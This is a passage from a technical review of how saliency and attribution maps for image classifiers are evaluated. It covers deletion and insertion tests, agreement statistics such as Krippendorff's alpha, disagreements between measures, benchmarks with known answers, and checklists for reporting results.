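Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes, to compare them fairly with methods that use only attention. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for a random order. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that part of the usual advantage of gradient methods comes from being given the class to explain. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals discarded negative values, so the loss of class information may not account for the whole change.

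The study covers only one task, one network and 116 scans. The network was right only 57% of the time, although it was better at separating malignant scans from the rest. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a map should describe what a network does even when the network is wrong. That is true, but a less confident network starts with a lower output score, which leaves less room for any map to show an effect. The paper also gives two deletion scores for GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, without explaining the difference.

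### What a good replacement rule leaves open

A realistic fill can restore the evidence it was meant to remove. If a dog's head is masked but its body is still visible, a diffusion model may paint a new head in the hole, and the output score will stay high. The tester cannot tell from the score whether the head was unimportant or the fill restored it. Averaging over many fills would not help if nearly all of them contain a head.

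Nor does a better fill solve the case of the two birds, where removing one leaves the score unchanged under any replacement rule.

Researchers also disagree about what an output test should find. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examines linear models, where setting an input's weight to zero removes it without the distortion that replacing pixels might cause. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the light in the room, and a background pixel records only the light. A sensible model subtracts the second from the first. If the object contributes 3 and the light 5, the model computes 8 − 5 = 3. Without the background pixel, its output is 8, so an output test marks that pixel as important, even though the pixel alone contains no information about the object.

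The paper counts this as a fault in the test. If a map is supposed to show what the model used, the test is right, because the model did use the background pixel. But the same map would mislead a doctor who reads a marked region as a sign of disease.

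## Whether output tests agree with one another

Output tests can rank the same attribution methods differently. The ranking can also change from one photograph to the next, or when the tester fills holes with grey instead of random colours. Averaging over many photographs evens out the differences between photographs, but not those caused by the choice of test or its settings.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, made the first systematic check. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy, and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. The maps came from four attribution methods:

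- the raw gradient
- the gradient multiplied by the pixel values
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive values
- DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLift maps over several reference images

They also scored the output of an edge detector. It never consults the network, so a good test should rank it low.

Tomsett and colleagues ran three output tests on each map: AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, AOPC with the least relevant first, and faithfulness correlation with one pixel per set. For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in an image, one at a time. They used two replacement rules, the dataset's mean colour and random colours.

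### Krippendorff's alpha

When several psychologists give the same patient the same set of tests, researchers check whether their results agree. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed this idea and treated each image as an examiner. On every image, an output test produces a ranking of the attribution methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

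For rankings without ties, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the ranks that a method gets on two images. $D_e$ is what that average would be if the ranks were random. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With many images, alpha equals the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

Suppose three methods rank A, B, C on half the images and B, A, C on the other half. Two images with different rankings have squared rank differences of 1, 1 and 0, which average ⅔. Half of all image pairs have different rankings, so $D_o=⅓$. Random ranks from 1 to 3 give $D_e=\tfrac43$, so alpha is $1-D_o/D_e=0.75$.

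Tomsett and colleagues say that alpha values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses alpha to check a panel of five judges and gives similar conventional cut-offs of 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones. The example with three methods passes the lower cut-off, yet the test does not show whether A or B is better. Its alpha is high only because C always comes last, and would be 0 without C.

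### Disagreement between images

None of the tests came close to 0.65. The table gives the values that Tomsett and colleagues found, using 100 replaced pixels for AOPC:

| Output test | Mean fill, with edge detector | Mean fill, without it | Random fill, with edge detector | Random fill, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
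| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which usually ranked near the bottom when the test started with the most relevant pixels. It has the same effect as C in the example. Without it, the alpha for the same test is 0.37.

Low values of alpha do not make a ranking over the whole dataset unreliable. If the rankings from two images have an average correlation of $\alpha$, then the average rankings from two separate sets of $N$ images have a correlation of about

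$$\frac{N\alpha}{1+(N-1)\alpha}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, also from psychological testing. With an alpha of 0.13, sets of 100 images give a correlation of 0.94. Even an alpha of 0.04 gives 0.81 with 100 images and 0.98 with 1,000. Averaging can therefore produce a repeatable ranking, although nearly tied methods may still swap places.

The average is less useful for interpreting a single map. The 2024 journal version of Gevaert and colleagues' study applied 14 measures to 17 attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored higher than DeepLift on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures, so always choosing DeepSHAP would still give the lower-scoring map for 20% to 40% of them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepLift scored higher on most images, so the better method can also depend on the dataset.

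Alpha varied between datasets too. Most measures had their highest alpha on the two collections of small greyscale images, and insertion had a low alpha on nearly every dataset. Gevaert and colleagues recommend statistical tests over many images before drawing conclusions about a dataset. They also suggest choosing the measures with a pilot study. In their example, they ran every measure on 64 ImageNet images and discarded those with an alpha below 0.3.

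Selecting measures by alpha favors consistent measures, whether or not they are accurate. Total variation would probably have a high alpha, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes its maps smooth on almost any image. The resulting ranking would be highly consistent but contain no information about what the network did.

A low alpha may also reflect real differences between images. Psychologists who examine the same patient should reach the same result, but a network makes a separate decision about each image, and the most faithful method may vary between decisions. Tomsett and colleagues call their analogy imperfect but still hold that a valid measure must be reliable.

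### Training the network for steadier rankings

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing how they trained the network. They added images with masked or blurred regions, like those that output tests create, and they added adversarial examples. They also replaced the usual training loss, $-\log p$, with the focal loss

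$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The extra factor shrinks the loss on images that the network already classifies confidently, which discourages overconfidence. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strong this effect is.

They trained a ResNet-50 with every combination of these changes on five datasets: birds, cars, aircraft, endoscopy images and human embryos. They then ran eight output tests on the maps from 12 attribution methods, using 100 to 200 images per dataset.

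All three changes together raised alpha by 0.083 on average. Masked images and focal loss raised it by 0.067, while adversarial examples alone lowered it by 0.013. The effects varied widely. On the car photographs, masked images and focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one output test but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

Gomez and Mouchère also calculated what share of the images they would need to get the same winner with 95% probability. For Grad-CAM and three related methods, masked images and focal loss cut the share from 47% to 29%. For four methods that alter the image, the share rose from 70% to 76%, even though their alpha rose by 0.11. Alpha measures agreement over the whole ranking, so it can rise without making the winner clearer.

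The new training also lowered accuracy on the bird photographs, from 76.6% to 73.9% with masked images and focal loss, and to 70.0% with all three changes. As with the retraining in ROAR, the maps now explain a different network, so the method that scores best on it may not be the best one for the original. Gomez and Mouchère did not test whether their training made different measures agree, and they leave that question to future work.

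### When one setting reverses the ranking

In the test by Tomsett and colleagues, the ranking of methods reversed when the least relevant pixels were removed first instead of the most relevant. With the most relevant removed first, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values ranked first with mean fill, and DeepSHAP ranked first with random fill. With the least relevant removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest with both fills, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values ranked last. The averages over 10,000 images had very narrow confidence intervals, so testing more images would not have resolved the contradiction.

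Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector assigns little importance to large areas of uniform colour. Replacing these areas with the mean colour removes hardly any information, so the output score stays high, which counts as success when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. Second, when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, mean fill gives every pixel along an edge the same colour. This changes the contrast but leaves a visible line in the same place. Random colours break up the line, and they improved the scores of both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition.

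The other reason is that DeepSHAP and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values assign negative importance to pixels that count against the class. The least-relevant-first order removes the most negative pixels first, which should raise the output score. But the network already gave a probability above 0.99 on 59% of the images, so the score on those images had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower, both methods beat a random order. Removing the pixels with importance closest to zero first would have avoided this problem, but the test would then have measured something different.

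Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalising from one network and one dataset, and present their results as an illustration that output tests can be unreliable. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey cited the study for a stronger claim, that the method one measure ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Their advice to report several measures and any disagreements between them holds even if complete reversals are rare.

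### Different fills and different networks

Gevaert and colleagues concluded that the choice of replacement rule matters little once a tester has chosen a measure. On ImageNet, deletion scores using mean colour, blur and random colours as replacements correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.87. Insertion scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.89.

However, they computed these correlations over images, separately for each attribution method, and then averaged them. A high value means that images with high scores under one fill tend to have high scores under another, not that the attribution methods rank in the same order under both. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between AOPC scores with the two fills, yet the top-scoring method still changed with the fill. This distinction explains how Gevaert's correlations can be high even though Blücher and colleagues got 17 different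 rankings of methods by varying the fill, region size and network.

Gevaert and colleagues also suggest saving computation by keeping only one order of removal, because they found strong negative correlations between the scores for the two orders. But the meaning of a negative correlation depends on whether the scores have been flipped. With raw output scores, a low value is good in one order and a high value is good in the other, so a negative correlation means that the two orders agree. If the tester first flips the scores so that higher is always better, a negative correlation means that they disagree, and the result could depend on which order is kept. In either case, the correlation is calculated across images, so it does not show whether the same method would score best in both orders.

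*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran deletion and insertion with nine replacement rules on 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. The deletion ranking depended too heavily on the rule to be reliable, as it had on a ResNet50. Insertion was more stable than deletion, but less stable than it had been on the ResNet50. The paper suggests the architecture and the altered images used in training as likely causes.

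*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares transformers and convolutional networks, attributes conflicting results in the literature to inconsistent replacement rules, datasets and thresholds. It keeps all of these settings fixed in the Quantus toolkit. This makes its own comparisons fair, but different settings might produce a different winner. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a vision transformer, reports the results for both orders of removal and the gap between them, so readers can see where the two orders conflict.

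### When different measures choose different methods

Two tests can score the same map differently because they alter different amounts of the image. Faithfulness correlation, as Tomsett and colleagues used it, alters one pixel at a time, while AOPC accumulates up to 100 replacements. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, the correlation between the two scores was 0.34 for the raw gradient, 0.24 for deep Taylor decomposition, 0.11 for the gradient multiplied by the pixel values and 0.00 for DeepSHAP. The tests therefore hardly agreed on which images each method explained well. These correlations, too, were calculated across images, so they don't show whether the tests would rank the methods alike.

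*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares how different measures rank attribution methods. The researchers applied 20 measures, 11 of which concern faithfulness, to 17 methods on nine datasets of photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes. They used three networks for each dataset, one of them a transformer, and obtained 378,000 scores, 50 for each of 7,560 combinations.

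The table ranks four methods on images by seven of those measures. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that uses training images as baselines. LRP Attention combines LRP with a transformer's attention weights. Region perturbation is the test Samek and colleagues used for AOPC, with squares of random colour. IROF removes irregular segments, and pixel flipping removes small groups of pixels.

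| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | Expected Gradients | LRP Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | 3 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| IROF | 5 | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Deletion | 15 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Insertion | 12 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| ROAD | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 16 | 11 | 6 |

LIME scores poorly on most of the measures, but Occlusion ranks third by region perturbation and 16th by pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues explain that Occlusion, a sliding-window method, covers squares of the image much as region perturbation does. Its maps assign importance to whole areas, so they score worse when a test removes individual pixels. Gevaert and colleagues found a similar split on larger images. Grad-CAM, LIME and other methods with coarse maps scored best on some measures, while DeepLift, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which produce fine-grained maps, scored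 best on others.

Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures agreed more than chance would predict by checking whether the spread of a method's ranks was significantly smaller than that of random ranks. It was significantly smaller in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP (a relative of LIME), Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, DeepLift and two other methods. Ranks that failed the test were not necessarily random, because a spread estimated from 11 or fewer measures is imprecise and the test could miss moderate agreement.

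Most methods ranked similarly on transformers and convolutional networks. The methods that use attention weights had the widest spread, judging by the LRP Attention column. Part of that spread may come from how the study combined its scores. Attention methods only work on transformers, so their scores come from those alone, while the other methods' scores come from all three networks. If transformers' confidence falls more slowly as segments are removed, every attention method would look worse on IROF, where the three that Klein and colleagues tested took the bottom three places.

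Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting each method's average rank together with the spread. The average still depends on which measures are included. Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping produced similar rankings, so including all three counts one way of testing three times. ROAD, which is meant to correct a flaw in such tests, correlated negatively with them. Averaging over more images would not solve these problems, because measures can disagree even without sampling error. In Shanklin and colleagues' model with four inputs, the calculation has no sampling error, yet a different map scores best on each of the three measures.

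### Agreement without accuracy

Measures can also agree and still be wrong. The three complexity measures that Klein and colleagues included hardly disagreed, but all three tended to rate Grad-CAM and attention maps as more complex than speckled maps, while the speckled maps looked more complex to Klein and colleagues. The measures treat every pixel separately, so they count a solid region as many important pixels. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describes a similar failure among output tests, in which a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM beat leading methods on existing measures.

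Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, developed measures with much higher alphas that still contradict each other. These are not output tests, because they do not alter the image. Fresz and colleagues put four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. They assume that positive importance belongs on the first pair and negative importance on the second. Let $P$ be the total positive importance on a pair and $N$ the total size of the negative importance. Three of their measures are then

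$$\text{precision}=\frac{P_{\text{class}}}{P_{\text{class}}+P_{\text{other}}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{P_{\text{class}}}{P_{\text{class}}+N_{\text{class}}},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{N_{\text{other}}}{N_{\text{other}}+P_{\text{other}}}$$

On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics with a ResNet50, ranking eight attribution methods by precision gave an alpha of 0.71, well above any value in Tomsett's study. With VGG11, an older network, alpha was 0.56. The other measures apply only to the four methods that give negative values. For these four, alpha on the ResNet50 was 0.85 for recall and 0.49 for specificity.

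Fresz and colleagues found the highest alphas on a set of mosaics that the maps could barely explain. These mosaics combined photographs of two similar breeds, the Bernese Mountain Dog and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. For the four methods on a ResNet50, alpha was 0.98 for recall and 0.96 for specificity, but only 0.24 for precision.

Recall and specificity can each rank the methods almost identically on every mosaic, but the two rankings are in opposite orders. The formulas suggest that this is because both scores largely measure how often a method gives negative values. A map with no negative values has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, wherever it puts the positive ones. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own maps, gives almost no negative values, and on ImageNet it did well on recall and had a specificity close to 0.

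## How to tell which measure to trust

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose between measures that disagree. Some build cases in which they know part of the right map in advance. Others check how the scores react to changes in the network and the picture, or compare the scores with how well people perform a task using the maps. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure is right.

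### Grids in which only one picture can matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, put four photographs in a two-by-two grid and compute a map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive importance that falls in the right cell:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i} M^+_p}{\sum_{p} M^+_p}$$

Here $M^+_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. An even spread scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1.

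In the ordinary version of this test, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid, so it may use a dog in one corner as evidence for a similar breed in another. A map that marks both dogs may then be right. The mosaics that Fresz and colleagues used have the same weakness. Rao and colleagues built a stricter version called DiFull, which runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own classifier. Each output score then depends on only one photograph, so any importance a map gives to the other three is an error. DiFull doesn't replace any pixels, so it avoids the distortion that replacement causes.

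Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could affect the output, because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. Raw gradients and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly, but this was guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. In the Grid Pointing Game, these two gradient methods placed almost as much positive importance outside the correct cell as inside it.

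DiFull does not measure errors inside the correct cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A map scores 1 whether it fills that cell with random speckle or a uniform value.

The grids also show that some comparisons between methods are unfair. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers of a network, while Integrated Gradients explains all of them. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the last convolutional layer, the two methods localised about equally well.

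### What blurring did to the grid scores

Rao and colleagues found that blurring Integrated Gradients maps raised their scores in the Grid Pointing Game, and that wider blurs raised them more. On VGG11, the widest blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a picture 448 pixels wide. The blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's, even though the Integrated Gradients maps explained the whole network.

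For example, suppose half the pixels in the right cell have an importance of 3 and half have −2, while in the other cells half have 2 and half have −3. The right cell holds only a third of the positive importance. A wide blur cancels positive values against negative ones, leaving each cell's net contribution. Ignoring the borders, the right cell becomes a uniform 0.5 and the others become −0.5. The right cell now holds all the positive importance, so the score rises to 1. If the tester took absolute values first, as ATV does, every cell would average 2.5 and blurring could not separate them.

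This is a better argument for smoothing than readability, but it has limits. The gain appeared in the Grid Pointing Game, where the right answer is assumed. Blurring slightly lowered the scores in DiFull, where the right answer is certain, because it spread importance across the borders. The gain also depended on the network. Blurring a map of the gradient multiplied by the pixel values helped on VGG11 but gave no consistent gain on networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals.

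In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same trends across layers on seven convolutional networks. They describe DiFull as an artificial setting not found in typical networks, but a version that cuts fewer connections gave similar results. Failures in DiFull probably carry over to ordinary networks better than successes do. Grad-CAM uses one weight per feature map in any network, so it can make the same mistake outside DiFull. A perfect score for the raw gradient shows only that it ignores pixels with no connection to the output, and ordinary networks have few such pixels.

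Grids with known answers could also test measures. In DiFull, altering the disconnected copy doesn't change the output score, whatever the replacement rule. A deletion test would therefore penalise a map that ranks that copy highly. Total variation would not, because it gives a smooth patch the same score over the wrong photograph as over the right one.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced the artificial birds that Myana and colleagues later used. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each of the 50 species has a unique combination of these parts. The training set of 50,000 images includes birds with missing parts, so the network has seen such pictures before the test. If several species fit the remaining parts, the training label gives them equal probability.

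The test that Myana and colleagues borrowed compares the total importance of each part with the effect of removing that part. Other tests keep only the parts the map marks and check that the prediction stays the same, or remove those parts and check that the prediction changes.

In tests of 24 combinations of network and attribution method, Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any network. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because the parts are small. The order of the methods changed from one network to another, and every method did poorly at ranking the parts by importance.

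Hesse and colleagues suggest that attribution methods may be unable to convey relative importance, or that a map is too simple a summary of a network. The design of the dataset may also contribute. The available parts can form 2,592 different birds, each with 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in one part. If 50 species are drawn at random, about two thirds have no such neighbour among the other 49. Such a species can still be identified after any one part is removed, and the network learns from the training labels to keep giving the same answer. This is the same problem as with the two birds, but with parts instead of whole animals, so the falls in the output score may be small and their order partly accidental.

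Removing a part also defines its importance as the effect of that part alone. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which it may not. They also accept that the dataset doesn't fully represent natural images and recommend using it alongside tests on photographs. Results on the two can differ, as Myana and colleagues found when SmoothGrad did well on the birds but badly on insertion with photographs.

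A tester can also train an otherwise ordinary network so that the correct attribution is known in advance. Sarpong and Commey describe how Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues do this for text classifiers. The tester adds a telltale word to the training texts, confirms that the trained network relies on it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top. Yeh and colleagues did something similar with captioned pictures. Such a test fits best when the planted shortcut resembles the fault a developer is looking for.

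### Testing how measures react to changes

Without known answers, researchers can still check whether a measure behaves consistently. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool that applies two kinds of change to the picture or the network's weights. A good measure should give similar scores after a harmless change, which leaves the predicted class the same, and worse scores after a disruptive change, which alters the predicted class.

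MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from a statistical test of whether the scores before and after a change differ. The others are the share of attribution methods that keep their rank after a harmless change and the share of scores that worsen after a disruptive one. The table shows results for ImageNet with three attribution methods. The first two columns average the results for changes to the picture and to the weights.

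| Measure | Same rank after a harmless change | Worse score after a disruptive change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Gini index | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

With three methods, random rankings would agree a third of the time, so faithfulness correlation did no better than chance at keeping its ranking after changes too small to affect the prediction. It uses random sets of pixels, and drawing too few could be enough to cause this. Pixel flipping was much steadier, which is a good reason to choose it over faithfulness correlation at these settings.

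The table also shows why consistency is not enough. Entropy kept its ranking every time and had a better overall score than faithfulness correlation, even though it uses no information about the network beyond the map itself. Hedström and colleagues say that their method tests reliability, and that nobody can establish validity without known answers. They compare measures only within a category, such as faithfulness or complexity.

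MetaQuantus's scoring is questionable in two ways. First, when a harmless change has no systematic effect, the statistical test gives $p$-values that average about 0.5, so even a good measure will usually score about half on that part. This helps explain why no measure came close to an overall score of 1. Second, MetaQuantus penalises a measure of faithfulness if its score stays high after random noise ruins a network's weights. But a good attribution method should produce a faithful map of the ruined network, so the score need not fall.

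### Comparing measures with human performance

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) tested explanations with methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. It found that experiments with people gave a robust assessment of explanation quality, while measures computed without people ranked explanation methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the explanations were. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) also concludes that measures that involve people are not correlated with measures that don't.

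A low correlation with human performance does not prove that an output test fails to measure faithfulness, because a faithful map may be too speckled to help people. A high correlation is not proof of faithfulness either. If the task is to name the object in a picture, a map that outlines the object will help, even if the network relied on the background.

Human performance is better evidence of faithfulness when the task is about the network and the experimenter knows the right answer. The caption experiment by Yeh and colleagues met both conditions, but it was small and its best map was tailored to the task. The graduate students who rated gradient maps were not given a task of this kind.

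### Different measures for different claims

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement between measures by breaking each one into three choices. The tester decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the network's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. In their notation,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

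where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the output score. The comparisons $\omega$ come from a distribution $\nu$, the rule $\ell$ judges each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results.

| Measure | Altered inputs | Judgement of each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | squared error of the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of $n$ pixels replaced | fall in output, paired with the set's total importance | correlation |
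| AOPC | top $k$ regions replaced, for each $k$ | fall in output | mean |
| Insertion | top $k$ pixels restored, for each $k$ | output score | mean |

Shanklin and colleagues require a faithfulness measure to depend on the network's output. Total variation does not, so it falls outside their definition. They also exclude ROAR, which changes the network as well as the input.

They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one network, input and pair of explanations that the measures rank in opposite orders. Their model with four inputs shows how this can happen. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The map (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The map (2, 1, 4, 3) has an infidelity of

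$$\frac{(12-2)^2+(3-1)^2+(2-4)^2+(1-3)^2}{4}=28$$

The next test removes the top two inputs of each map together. Removing inputs 1 and 2, the first map's top two, lowers the output by 14. Removing inputs 3 and 4, the second map's top two, lowers it by 19, so the second map scores higher on this test. Removed separately, inputs 3 and 4 lower the output by only 2 and 1, because either can largely make up for the loss of the other. Removing one input at a time therefore hides their joint importance.

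This definition needs only one example, so meeting it doesn't show how often two measures disagree in practice. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures all require an explanation to match the network's behaviour, but each is based on a different interpretation of what the explanation means.

### The credit-notice case

The American rules on credit refusals show how an explanation's purpose can narrow the choice. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. Wells Fargo's procedure starts from an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values. It averages each factor's effect over every possible order of switching and names the factors with the largest averages.

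Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a higher output means a riskier application. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the output, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
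| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help most. That counts against the procedure, because the notices are partly meant to help people find errors. Ranking factors by their separate effects does not always work, because if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one alone changes nothing, and both would seem unimportant.

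Researchers could use this freedom to choose whichever measure favours their method. Shanklin and colleagues respond that researchers must justify each choice by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and report that justification. This requirement limits the choice somewhat in the credit case. A notice should show where an application fell short, so it should compare the applicant with one who barely qualified. The bank's illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor. But the setting did not determine how to divide joint effects, so a lender could still choose the more convenient rule.

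The reply is weaker for research papers that propose a general-purpose attribution method, because the method may not be meant for any particular use. Researchers can at least state what question they want to use a map to answer, and choose the measure before they see any scores.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" Suppose a network scores an image 0.6 for husky and 0.1 for shih-tzu. Removing one region changes these scores to 0.3 and 0.4, and removing another changes them to 0.3 and 0.05. A deletion test rates the two regions equally, because the husky score falls by 0.3 both times. But removing the first region reduces the gap between the breeds from 0.5 to −0.1, while removing the second reduces it only to 0.25, so the first region better explains why the network favored husky over shih-tzu.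 Elisha and colleagues propose measures based on such gaps, and others for broader groups, such as all dogs.

### Training an explainer on ten measures

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to satisfy many measures at once. They prove that a map whose values best track the effect of removing every possible set of inputs, if one exists, is optimal on ten common measures. Their proof requires that removing a set with more total importance never has a smaller effect than removing one with less.

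The four-input model shows that such a map may not exist. Input 1 has a larger separate effect than input 3, and input 2 has a larger one than input 4, so inputs 1 and 2 must have more total importance than inputs 3 and 4. But removing inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the output more. The theorem's assumption therefore fails in Shanklin and colleagues' example, so the theorem is compatible with the conflict they found.

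Guo and colleagues train a separate network, the explainer, to draw the maps. They collect maps from existing methods, discard near-duplicates and any map that scores too low on one of the ten measures, and train the explainer to imitate the rest. Later in training, they reward it directly for a high correlation between importance and the effect of removal.

They then compare the explainer with existing methods on the same ten measures. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, its average rank was between 1.8 and 4.4. It came first on ten tasks and tied for first on the other two. Because the measures helped select the explainer's training data, this shows that a program can learn to score well on all ten together, but not that the measures are right. Several of the measures are also closely related, such as deletion and region perturbation.

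Average ranks also don't show how low some scores were. On ImageNet with a vision transformer called DeiT, the explainer had the best average rank, but its faithfulness correlation was only 0.026. LIME and Kernel SHAP used only ten samples each in the comparison, which is very few for methods that estimate importance from a network's responses to altered inputs.

Once trained, DeepFaith's explainer produces maps without running the network it explains. Replacing that network's weights with random ones would not change the maps until the explainer was retrained, so DeepFaith would fail the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues in its usual form. A DiFull grid or a planted shortcut would be a more independent check than the ten measures used to train the explainer.

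### What a comparison of methods should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods:

1. the model and the exact output score
2. the unit of explanation, such as pixels or regions, and any clipping, smoothing or removal of signs
3. the baseline
4. what it means to remove an input
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and violates
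7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

The one-paragraph example for Integrated Gradients specifies a ResNet-50, the output score before conversion to a probability, a blurred baseline and 200 steps, with an integration error below 1%. It also reports an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the starting image and the number of pixels restored at each step, so another team could reproduce the map but not the score.

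A comparison of methods therefore needs more detail about the measures:

- the question that the maps should answer, and why the chosen measure fits it
- the replacement rule, region size, order of removal and share of the picture altered
- the score of a random order under the same settings
- how the measure handles differences in scale between maps
- which images the researchers used to tune each method, and whether they used the same measure for tuning and testing
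- the spread of scores across images, and any measures that rank the methods differently

Sarpong and Commey also recommend two steps before reporting that two attribution methods disagree. The first is to confirm that both methods explain the same output score in the same units, with matching baselines and the same definition of a missing input. The second is to rerun each method with more steps or samples to measure its approximation error. If the maps still differ by more than that error, the disagreement is substantive.
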